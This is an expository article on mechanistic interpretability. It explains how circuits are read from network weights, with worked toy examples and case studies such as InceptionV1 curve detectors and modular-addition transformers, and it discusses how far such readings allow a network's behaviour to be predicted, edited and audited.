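# Reading circuits from a neural network's weights: how far it makes behaviour predictable and auditable

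## Weights, activations and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. One approach studies the network's weights, the numbers learned in training that control how strongly each unit affects another. The weights and the input together determine everything the network computes, so researchers hope to read the weights roughly as an engineer reads a program. They want to predict and change what a network does, and to audit it, which means establishing whether it has some behaviour even on inputs nobody has tested. Researchers developed this approach on image classifiers from 2018 onwards and extended it to language models in 2021.

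### One small layer

A simple network might take two numbers as input, the brightness of a left pixel and of a right pixel. It has one layer of two units, or neurons. Neuron A has a weight of 1 on the left pixel and −1 on the right, so it computes left minus right. Neuron B has the opposite weights and computes right minus left. Each neuron then applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, its value for that input. An output unit adds the two activations, with a weight of 1 on each.

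| Input (left, right) | A before and after ReLU | B before and after ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | 3 → 3 | −3 → 0 | 3 |
| (2, 5) | −3 → 0 | 3 → 3 | 3 |
| (4, 4) | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 |

The network measures contrast by outputting the absolute difference between the pixels. The weights are the same in every row and only the activations change. Without the ReLU, A and B would cancel on every input and the output would always be zero. The ReLU also lets a weight affect the output on some inputs but not others. For example, the weight from B to the output has no effect in the first row.

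Larger networks repeat this arithmetic, usually with a constant (a bias) added to each neuron. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes every neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 as a weighted sum of neurons in the previous layer, followed by a ReLU. The earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

### The transformer

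Most language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and predicts the next token. The description here follows *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Much later work on circuits adopts that paper's way of writing out the architecture.

An embedding matrix, W_E, turns each token into a vector. This is the initial value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Nothing else changes the stream, so its value at any depth is the embedding plus the sum of the layer outputs so far. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix, W_U, turns the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing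 by the sum of the exponentials.

The layers between are of two types, which alternate. An attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, moving information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors from that position and every earlier one. Softmax turns the results into shares that add up to one, called the attention pattern. The head then mixes the value vectors from those positions in these shares and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head's four matrices act only in two pairs. The product of the query and key matrices determines where the head attends, and the product of the value and output matrices determines what it carries over. Both products are fixed, while the attention pattern depends on the text.

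A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each position separately and resembles the contrast detector above. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies ReLU or a smoother variant, multiplies the result by a second matrix, and adds the output back to the stream.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a very small transformer with one attention layer of four heads and one MLP layer of 1,024 neurons. Its residual stream has 256 dimensions and its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens. It has about 2.9 million weights, more than two thirds of them in the embedding and unembedding matrices. GPT-3, by comparison, has 96 layers. Most large transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it, a step called layer normalisation. Elhage and colleagues ignore this step in their algebra, and Turner, Wu and Batson built their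 model without it.

### Virtual weights

Because the residual stream only ever adds, the direct effect of one component on a later one is a product of matrices, however many layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues call the entries of that product virtual weights. Suppose the stream has two dimensions. An early layer has two neurons, and its output matrix W_O has the columns (2, 1) and (0, 3): these are the vectors that the neurons add to the stream for each unit of activation. A later layer also has two neurons, P and Q, and its input matrix W_I has the rows (1, −2) and (0, 1). The product W_I W_O then contains four virtual weights:

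| | Early neuron 1, adds (2, 1) | Early neuron 2, adds (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Later neuron P, reads (1, −2) | 1×2 − 2×1 = 0 | 1×0 − 2×3 = −6 |
| Later neuron Q, reads (0, 1) | 0×2 + 1×1 = 1 | 0×0 + 1×3 = 3 |

Neuron 1 has no direct effect on P, although each uses both dimensions of the stream. Neuron 2 strongly inhibits P. Neither fact is visible in W_O or W_I alone.

The simplest transformer has no layers, so it embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. Its whole behaviour is given by the product W_U W_E, a table with one entry for each pair of a current token and a possible next token. Training moves this table towards the statistics of which word follows which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Every larger transformer contains the same product as the direct path from input to output.

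Each pair of endpoints has its own virtual weight, so there are many of them. When Turner, Wu and Batson replaced the MLP layer of their 2.9-million-weight model with a more interpretable substitute and wrote the model out as virtual weights, they had about 331 million.

The product is exact only for the direct path. If the route from one neuron to another passes through a nonlinearity, multiplying the matrices can be misleading. For the contrast detector, multiplying the output weights (1, 1) by the input weights gives (0, 0), as if neither pixel had any influence. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in InceptionV1, where some neurons detect the boundary between finely and coarsely textured regions, whichever side the fine texture is on. The weights for the two cases cancel when multiplied across two layers, so earlier neurons with a strong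 influence seem to have none.

### Features, circuits and ablation

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle in an image. Sometimes a single neuron represents a feature, and sometimes a direction does, meaning a fixed weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. Researchers need directions because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Networks can also represent more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

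The definition of a feature is not fully settled. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah finds it unsatisfactory to count any function of the input as a feature, because "car or cat" would then be as good a feature as "car". Olah prefers to define features as the independent units into which a network's representation can be broken down, but concedes that this definition is fuzzier.

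Olah and colleagues (2020) define a circuit as a part of the network consisting of features and the weights that join them. The contrast detector is a circuit of five nodes. More recent definitions put more emphasis on function. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a review, describes circuits as subgraphs that implement specific algorithmic functions, and the aim of circuit analysis as finding the smallest subnetwork responsible for a behaviour. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, most current methods of finding circuits identify the computation behind one generated token. A circuit found that way describes what the network computes on a particular prompt, whereas the weights between two features are the same on every input.

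Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means removing it or scaling it down, and seeing what changes in the output. They usually multiply its activation by zero. Ablating neuron B in the contrast detector leaves the output for (5, 2) at 3 but cuts the output for (2, 5) from 3 to 0, so whether B appears to matter depends on the inputs chosen for the test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that crude ablations can also push activations outside the range that real data produce, and the resulting damage may then come more from the unusual input to later layers than from the loss of the component. Virtual weights are harder to ablate individually because thousands of them share the same few dimensions of the stream, so no edit to the original matrices removes just one. To remove one, Turner, Wu and Batson had to run the expanded version of their model.

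### Loss and KL divergence

Two numbers measure how far a model departs from the original after an ablation or an edit. The first is loss, which measures how well the model predicts real text. The loss for one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and researchers average it over many tokens. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A model that gives equal probability to each of 4,096 tokens has a loss of ln 4096, or 8.32 nats. The small transformer of Turner, Wu and Batson reaches 3.38 nats on text held back from training, which is about as uncertain as an even choice among 29 tokens. If loss rises by 0.01 nats, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens falls by about one per cent.

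The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the changed model's predictions with the original's, regardless of which token was correct. If the original model assigns each possible next token a probability p and the changed model assigns it q, the divergence is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all tokens. It is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical and positive otherwise, and it is also measured in nats.

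An edit can change a model's output probabilities, and so give a nonzero KL divergence, without changing the loss. For example, the original model might give three tokens the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the edited model might give them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. If the first token is correct, the loss is 0.51 nats for both models. The KL divergence is 0.22 nats because the models assign different probabilities to the other two tokens. Turner, Wu and Batson use both measures on single weights. They use an estimate of the KL divergence to measure how much a weight affects the output, and the change in loss to measure whether the weight improves predictions.

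### Outputs, activations and weights

The easiest way to study a model is to sample its outputs. Barez and colleagues define this behavioural approach as studying pairs of inputs and outputs over a finite test set, with the model treated as a black box. Observing activations requires access to the model's internals. It also requires inputs, since activations exist only while the network is running. Researchers typically train a small classifier, called a probe, on a layer's activations to detect, for example, whether a word is a noun. Static weight analysis means reading the weights without running the network on data. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), which gives a language model another network's weights as text but no way to run that network, describes this task as "closer to reading a program than to observing a computation".

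The contrast detector shows how sampling outputs, recording activations and reading weights differ. Someone who samples outputs only for images with a brighter left pixel will conclude that the network subtracts right from left, and every test on such images will be consistent with that. Recording activations on the same images also shows that neuron B never fires. The weights show in advance that B will fire when the right pixel is brighter, but not whether the network will ever receive such an image.

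Researchers often combine the last two methods, and a formula that *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) takes from earlier work shows how the two differ. The paper uses transcoders, which are wider, sparsely active networks trained to imitate one MLP layer with units that are easier to interpret. The contribution of an earlier unit to a later one is the earlier unit's activation, which depends on the input, times a fixed number called a virtual weight. The paper's method, WeightLens, uses the virtual weights to propose tokens that should activate a unit, then runs the model on those tokens and keeps only the ones that do. The method includes this check because many units respond to context, and for those the weights alone can mislead.

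### Where the programme came from

Researchers tried to look inside neural networks long before they used the word "circuit". In the 1990s they extracted finite state automata, which are simple rule-following machines, from recurrent networks, and Barez and colleagues count this among the forerunners of today's work. Weights got little attention. Voss and colleagues write that before their project, people commonly visualised the first layer of vision models, where the weights connect directly to pixel colours, reasoned by hand about toy networks, or computed summary statistics. To their knowledge, nobody had mapped the weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms.

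In 2018, Chris Olah began trying to explain neurons in terms of their weights. He and colleagues at OpenAI presented the approach in a talk in 2019 and published it in the journal Distill in 2020, as a series of articles about the vision model InceptionV1. In 2021, a group at Anthropic that included Olah applied the approach to transformers, starting with models that had at most two layers and no MLPs. Both projects used multiplied-out weights, which the vision work called "expanded weights", but these are much better justified in transformers because the residual stream is purely additive.

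Both groups compared the task to reverse engineering, in which a programmer recovers readable source code from a compiled program. In Olah's 2022 essay, the weights correspond to the compiled program, the architecture to the processor that runs it, the activations to the contents of memory, and a neuron or direction to a variable. A weight becomes readable only once somebody has worked out what the activations at both of its ends represent, just as a line such as y = x + 5 is uninformative until one knows what x and y stand for. This is harder for networks than for software, because most bytes in memory hold a single thing, while many neurons do not.

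Olah and colleagues argued that claims about circuits are falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do.

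## Why a known circuit should predict more than a test sample

Years after a large language model is trained, its developers and users still find that it can do things nobody knew about, some of them harmful. Elhage and colleagues gave this as a reason for reverse engineering transformers. Someone who understood the computation might look for problems systematically, instead of coming across them one by one in testing, and perhaps foresee problems in models not yet built.

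The argument behind this hope has five premises:

1. Circuits carry out a network's behaviour. What the network does on an input is the work of particular features and weights, and not of all of them at once.
2. Researchers can identify these circuits from the weights.
3. Someone who knows a circuit can tell what the network will do on inputs that nobody has tested.
4. The same person can tell which weights to change in order to change the behaviour.
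5. Someone with a full list of the circuits can rule a behaviour out, because nothing on the list produces it.

The last three premises rely on the weights being the same on every input. This is why Turner, Wu and Batson, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call the goal a "context-independent" description of the network.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) explains why the description should be about the weights themselves. Transcoders and similar tools imitate a layer with simpler functions of a different form, so it is hard to trace what they reveal back to the parameters that do the computing. Researchers therefore struggle to work out which edits to the weights would have a predictable effect, and how the network will behave on inputs from a different distribution than the one they studied.

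### What a clean test record establishes

If a developer runs a model on a million inputs drawn at random from users' queries and sees no failures, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is no higher than about 3 in a million. This is because the probability of a million clean tests is (1 − p)^1,000,000, where p is the true failure rate, and that probability drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3 in a million. Within this bound, a service that answers a billion queries a day could still fail about 3,000 times a day. In general, n clean tests give an upper bound of about 3/n at the same confidence level.

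The bound holds only while queries come from the same distribution. If one query in ten million is of a type that always causes a failure, a million random tests will miss that type about 90 per cent of the time. If its share later rises to 1 per cent, because users' habits change or somebody discovers how to trigger the failure, the service will fail ten million times a day. Testers can improve their chances of finding such queries by searching for them instead of sampling at random, but then a test with no failures no longer bounds the failure rate.

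### A unit that fires once in a million

A network with a single unit, ReLU(x1 + x2 + … + x20 − 19), is a simple example of the advantage of reading weights. Each of the twenty inputs is either 0 or 1, so their sum exceeds 19 only if every input is 1. The unit then outputs 1, and otherwise it outputs 0. It therefore fires on only one of the 2^20 (1,048,576) possible combinations of inputs.

A tester who draws 100,000 of these input combinations at random will miss the one that makes the unit fire about 91 per cent of the time, since (1 − 1/1,048,576)^100,000 is roughly 0.91. A 95 per cent chance of finding it takes about 3.1 million tests. If the unit has forty inputs and a bias of −39, the same chance takes about 3.3 trillion tests, but someone reading the weights has only twenty more numbers to look at and can see at once which combination makes the unit fire.

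The reader can also work out the effect of an edit without running anything. Changing the bias from −19 to −20 makes the unit output 0 for every combination of inputs. Changing it to −18 makes the unit fire for 21 combinations. It then outputs 2 when all the inputs are 1, and 1 when exactly one of them is 0.

Real networks are harder to analyse than this example, where the meaning of each input is known and every combination of inputs can occur. Deep inside a language model, x1 to x20 would be features computed by earlier layers, and some might exclude each other. If x1 meant "the sentence has one word" and x2 meant "the sentence has ten words", the unit would never fire, and nobody could tell that from the unit's weights alone.

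Researchers can also estimate a network's average output from its weights, at least in random networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a method for doing this in wide random networks with less computation than running them on many inputs. It is not known whether such methods can match sampling for random networks that are very deep, or for narrow ones when the estimate must be very precise. Trained networks are also an open problem. According to the paper, estimates for them will probably require the training trajectory, the history of how the weights changed, to separate structure from randomness. If so, the finished weights may not be enough for an efficient estimate, even though they determine everything the network does.

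### Predictable, modifiable, auditable

Prediction, modification and auditing each require more knowledge than the last.

A behaviour is *predictable* from a circuit if someone who knows the circuit can say, before running the network, what the network will do on a new input. This requires that the description of the circuit is correct and that nothing else in the network overrides the circuit on that input.

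A behaviour is *modifiable* if that person can specify a change to the weights and say in advance how it will affect the behaviour and what it will leave unchanged. Ordinary further training does not meet this definition, because it changes behaviour without a prediction of these effects. To make that prediction, the person also has to know what else uses the same weights, and whether another part of the network can produce the behaviour after the change.

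A behaviour is *auditable* if someone can establish whether any input in a stated set produces it. To show that the behaviour is absent, the auditor must account for every part of the network that could produce it on any of those inputs. One correct circuit does not provide this completeness.

Suppose the example network has a second unit, whose output is added to that of the first. It has weights of 1 on the first ten inputs, −1 on the last ten, and a bias of −9, so it fires only when the first ten inputs are 1 and the last ten are 0. An auditor who has read only the first unit has a correct circuit. She can correctly predict that the network will respond when all twenty inputs are 1, and that changing the first unit's bias to −20 will remove this response. But she would be wrong to conclude that the network's output is then always zero, because the second unit still fires on its one input.

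The curve detectors in InceptionV1 show the same gap in a trained network. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons detect curves at particular angles. For example, they could read a curve-detection algorithm off the weights, and when they set all the weights by hand to implement it, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. But they write that their arguments do not fully exclude some rare secondary case in which the neurons fire for something else, and they found many smaller weights whose role they did not understand. Their work is strong evidence for predicting how the neurons respond to curves, but it cannot guarantee that only curves make them fire.

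Two leading research groups have moved away from trying to explain models completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could work on directly. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate misbehaviour in current models and to catch it as it happens. This work is useful without a complete list of circuits, but an auditor who wants to rule out a behaviour by reading circuits still needs one.

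### Whether circuits have boundaries

This argument assumes that there are circuits to find. Some critics question whether a circuit has definite boundaries, and others question whether a large network has any mechanism short enough to describe.

The pseudonymous CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) set out to reconcile circuits with gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights step by step during training. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* starts from a Darwinian picture in which circuits are the units that training selects. The picture's predictions depend heavily on what exactly counts as a circuit, and the obvious answers do not seem consistent. CarolusRenniusVitellius first treated this as a detail to settle later, but now considers it the main problem. The essay proposes working backwards, by looking for the parts of a network that training keeps or discards together, but presents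 this as an incomplete answer.

Formal tests do not settle the matter either. In an earlier study of a language model, Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit: it should reproduce the behaviour on its own (faithfulness), include every component that contributes (completeness) and include nothing superfluous (minimality). *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* found that, under the formal versions of these criteria, a circuit that passes all three can contain a smaller circuit that also passes, and some incomplete circuits become complete when a component is removed.

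Researchers may also find circuits where there are none. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) took the title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* from a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. When they applied standard statistics, regions of its brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. Méloux and colleagues point out that several interpretability methods, including some that intervene on the network, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The same evidence may also fit several explanations equally well, which is a problem of identifiability. Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty and testing it against explicit alternatives.

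One reply is to define a mechanism more precisely. Bushnaq and colleagues look for components of the weights that meet four conditions. The components must add up to the network's actual weights. As few of them as possible should matter on any one input. Those few should be enough to compute the output, whichever combination of the others is removed. Each component should also be as simple as possible. The first condition is especially useful for an audit, because components that add up to the whole network account for every weight, however the weights are divided. Some components may still be impossible to interpret.

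These conditions assume that the network is modular, with different parts doing different things on different inputs. Without that, Bushnaq and colleagues say, it could not be split into functional units. They concede in a footnote that one has to accept on philosophical grounds that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend the assumption by arguing that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract, and that an explanation's faithfulness to a model is well defined. Another option is to build networks whose parts are easier to separate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues train models with most weights held at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections.

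Unclear circuit boundaries matter less for prediction than for auditing. Two researchers might disagree about whether the circuit around the twenty-input unit includes the earlier layers that compute its inputs, and still make the same correct predictions. But an auditor has to list everything that could produce the behaviour, so she needs some way of knowing that unclear boundaries haven't led her to leave something out.

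### Whether a large model has a short description

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott raise the other doubt in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that large neural networks, like the weather, are complex systems with huge numbers of weak and nonlinear interactions. Meteorologists do not track individual molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should likewise start from patterns across many neurons.

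Their main argument is that a short explanation probably cannot capture everything an advanced model does. The model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph were enough, they say, a far smaller model could probably do the same job. They quote Geoffrey Hinton's similar remark from 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, somebody would have solved that problem long ago. A summary can keep a model's main features, but it loses the edge cases, where risks often arise.

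They also cite work from 2023, when DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, performs one task. The components the researchers found did worse when the task's format changed slightly, so the explanation was at best partial.

The argument about length is convincing against a one-paragraph account of a whole model, but the five premises do not require one. Programmers work on software with millions of lines by understanding the parts they need, and an auditor could use a computer to search a description too long to read. A description can also be much longer than a paragraph and still far smaller than a terabyte. A hundred characters on each of a million neurons would take up 100 megabytes, compared with 64 gigabytes for 32 billion weights at two bytes each. Rare behaviours can also have short descriptions. The twenty-input unit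 fires once in a million cases, and one line is enough to describe it.

Several studies from late 2026 suggest that single neurons, at least, often have short descriptions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model with about 35 billion parameters. When they removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations each time the model ran, its loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They then had AI agents describe what each tested neuron responds to. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Using the descriptions, the researchers also wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens, so the descriptions successfully predicted responses to inputs that a very large sample did not contain.

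Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that in another model, Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related ones. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on the thresholds chosen. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. In at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" for both the Gospel writer and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. Its effect on the output is simple, but an automated description of when it fires does not mention the name.

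This evidence weakens the claim that language models are too tangled to describe in pieces. It does less to resolve the worry about edge cases, because most of the figures are averages over ordinary text. Deleting the twenty-input unit would change the output on one input in a million, which would barely affect an average. Tigges and colleagues' descriptions also work best for strong activations, and the weak ones they removed may matter on unusual inputs. Cammarata estimates that 2 to 4 per cent of poles are not yet understood. In a model with a million poles, an auditor could not yet explain what 20,000 to 40,000 of them do.

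## Small networks whose weights have been read in full

The best evidence that researchers can read a computation from weights comes from three cases published between 2020 and 2023. One is a family of curve-detecting neurons that makes up a small part of the image classifier InceptionV1. The other two are complete networks: transformers with a single attention layer and no MLP, and a small transformer that does modular addition.

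### Curve detectors

InceptionV1 applies the same set of neurons at every position in an image. The weights from one type of neuron to another therefore form a small grid, with one number for each relative position. Olah and colleagues studied the 5×5 grids that lead to the curve detectors, which respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each detector responds to one orientation, and together they cover the full circle.

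These detectors get much of their input from cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer. When an early detector and a full one have the same orientation, the large positive weights in the grid connecting them lie along a curve, surrounded by small negative weights or zeros. The full detector therefore adds up short pieces of curve at the points where a longer curve would pass. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights at those points, so they inhibit the full detector. The pattern of weights rotates with the detector's orientation, so someone who understands one detector largely understands the whole family.

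The team could read the grids only after learning what the neurons at both ends respond to, which required data. The team generated images that made a neuron fire as strongly as possible, collected photographs that made it fire, and drew test curves at many angles. According to Olah's slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020), the team understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 neurons well by then, with about 80 per cent coverage in the early layers. The grids are also a simplification, because the team multiplied two successive sets of weights and ignored a ReLU between them.

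In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this reading by building a copy of the curve detectors with hand-set weights, based on the main ideas they had found in the original. According to Olah, a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. The artificial neurons responded to synthetic curves much like the natural ones did, across a range of radii and orientations. The copy was less robust to changes in colour and texture, so the reading captured the main algorithm but not everything that makes the originals work on photographs.

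Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network. They called this evidence anecdotal because they had not checked whether the same pattern of weights produced the detectors in each network.

### The car and dog circuit, reread

The same 2020 article described another InceptionV1 circuit, which became a standard example of superposition. One neuron detects cars by combining wheels at the bottom of its field of view with windows at the top. The next layer has no such neuron. Instead, the car neuron connects strongly to several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues concluded that the network was saving neurons by storing "car" across the dog detectors. Cars and dogs seldom appear together, so a later layer could still distinguish them.

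Cammarata, who co-wrote the article, now considers this a misreading. If the network stored the car feature this way, some later neuron would have to recover it from the combination of dog neurons, and Cammarata reports that none does. The 2026 essay attributes the pattern to ordinary generalisation and composition. Cammarata never saw another circuit like it and knows of no other published example.

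The original analysis correctly identified which neurons the weights connect but, if Cammarata is correct, misinterpreted what the connections are for. Determining their purpose requires more than one layer of weights, because the weights leaving the dog neurons are also needed. This correction concerns a single circuit, and researchers still disagree about how far superposition makes neurons illegible in general.

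### Skip-trigrams in a one-layer transformer

Elhage and colleagues read the weights of language models with one attention layer, no MLPs and no biases. Their main tool, path expansion, is ordinary algebra. A transformer is a product of layers, and multiplying the product out turns it into a sum with one term for each route from an input token to the output. For a one-layer model, the logits at the current position are

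(W_U W_E) t + Σ_h Σ_j A_hj (W_U W_OV,h W_E) t_j

Here t is the current token, t_j is the token at position j, and A_hj is the share of attention that head h gives to position j. W_OV,h is the product of the head's value and output matrices. The first term is the direct path, and the others are the heads' contributions.

Each head can then be written as two tables, each with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK table, W_Eᵀ W_QK,h W_E, gives the attention score, before softmax, for each pair of a current token and an earlier one. The OV table, W_U W_OV,h W_E, gives the effect of an attended token on the logit of every possible next token. Together the tables describe what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A … B C" in which an earlier token A and the current token B make C more likely to come next. For example, an earlier "Israel" and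 a current "K" make "nes" more likely, as in "Knesset".

Most of the patterns they found are a form of copying, in which an attended token raises its own probability. They counted the copying heads by looking at the eigenvalues of the OV tables. A positive eigenvalue means some group of tokens raises the logits of the same group. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in their model copy. They warn that positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but not proof, because a head with positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some tokens it attends to.

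The two tables also predict a particular type of error. Suppose a head helps the model complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". From both "in" and "at", it gives half its attention to "keep", and its OV table adds 4 to the logits of "mind" and "bay" for full attention. The head then adds 2 to both logits after either preposition, so it also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This happens because the effect is the share of attention, which depends on the current token, multiplied by an OV entry, which does not. If the head raises the logits for both correct phrases, it must also raise them for both wrong ones.

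Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the expanded tables but did not measure how much they increased the model's loss. The tables show that one head raises the probability of "keep in bay", but the model might still not write it, because the direct path could lower the probability of "bay" after "in", or another head could correct the error.

Skip-trigrams also describe these models incompletely, because tokens compete for attention. In the example, "keep" might have an exponentiated score of 4 and four other tokens a score of 1 each, which gives "keep" its share of 4/8. If the text also contains a token with a score of 32, the share falls to 4/40 and the head's effect on "mind" drops from 2 to 0.4, although no entry for "keep" has changed. Elhage and colleagues mention this dependence in a footnote. This competition lets even a one-layer model compute some functions that no sum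 of skip-trigrams can. The tables still determine the output for any given text, but a reader cannot tell how much one entry will matter without knowing what else the text contains.

Interpreting the tables also required data from outside the weights. The tables list correct patterns and errors side by side, and a reader needs to know English to tell them apart. The researchers understood some entries only after typing them into a search engine.

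Elhage and colleagues wrote of these one-layer models that "There's no longer any algorithmic mystery", but they qualified this by comparing their understanding to that of someone who knows how a huge linear regression or a large database works. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has some 2.5 billion entries. A model with 12 heads has 25 tables including the direct path, or more than 60 billion numbers, far too many to keep in mind. Someone with the tables can calculate what the model will do on a given text, but still lacks a short account of what it does in general.

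### Adding numbers on a circle

The third network has a much shorter description. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add two numbers modulo 113. Modular addition wraps round at a fixed number, as the hours on a clock do, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

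They found that the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the embedding holds the cosine and sine of that angle. The attention and MLP layers combine the values for a and b according to two identities from trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

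The output weights then give every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

On a clock face with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 becomes 240 degrees, with cosine −0.5 and sine −0.87, and 6 becomes 180 degrees, with cosine −1 and sine 0. The first identity gives (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5, and the second gives (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, which is two o'clock. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

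With 113 numbers on the circle, the correct answer scores 1 at frequency k = 1 and an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. The network widens this gap by adding the scores from five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

The first and last steps of this algorithm can be read from the weights. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to the embedding matrix to measure how much of each frequency it contains. Only six of the 56 frequencies were significant, and later layers mainly used five of those. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce the matrix of virtual weights from the MLP neurons to the logits with an error of less than 0.55 per cent of the matrix's size.

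For the step in between, the researchers had to run the network. They projected the MLP activations onto the ten directions and found that cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance. Of the 512 neurons, 433 were well approximated by a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. This evidence relies on activations, but the network has so few possible inputs that the researchers could use all of them instead of a sample.

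They then tested the account by ablation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 per cent. When they removed the ten directions from the MLP's output, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27 nats, higher than the 4.73 nats expected from random guessing. The formula explains 95 per cent of the variance in the logits, and replacing the logits with the formula also reduced the loss, so the part it omits was making the predictions slightly worse.

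Knowing the circuit also let Nanda and colleagues track changes during training that did not show in the network's answers. The network first memorised its training pairs and began to generalise only much later, a delay known as grokking. The researchers measured how well the network would do with only the five frequencies, and found that the circuit formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data. Loss on unseen pairs barely changed in that period and fell only afterwards. However, these measurements relied on having already identified the circuit in the finished network, and the researchers had no general way to predict when the loss would fall.

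### The same answers from different algorithms

Another network trained on the same task may learn a different algorithm, as Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with normal attention and some with attention fixed to be uniform. Both types could reach perfect accuracy, and both usually placed the numbers on circles. The models with normal attention used the algorithm Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. The models with uniform attention used a new one, called the pizza.

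The clock algorithm multiplies values for a and b, which attention can do. The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle, giving a midpoint inside it, like a topping on a pizza. The angle of this midpoint is either half the sum of the two angles or directly opposite, and the network has to double that angle. It can do so using absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t. ReLU neurons compute absolute values easily, as they did in the contrast detector for the difference between two pixels.

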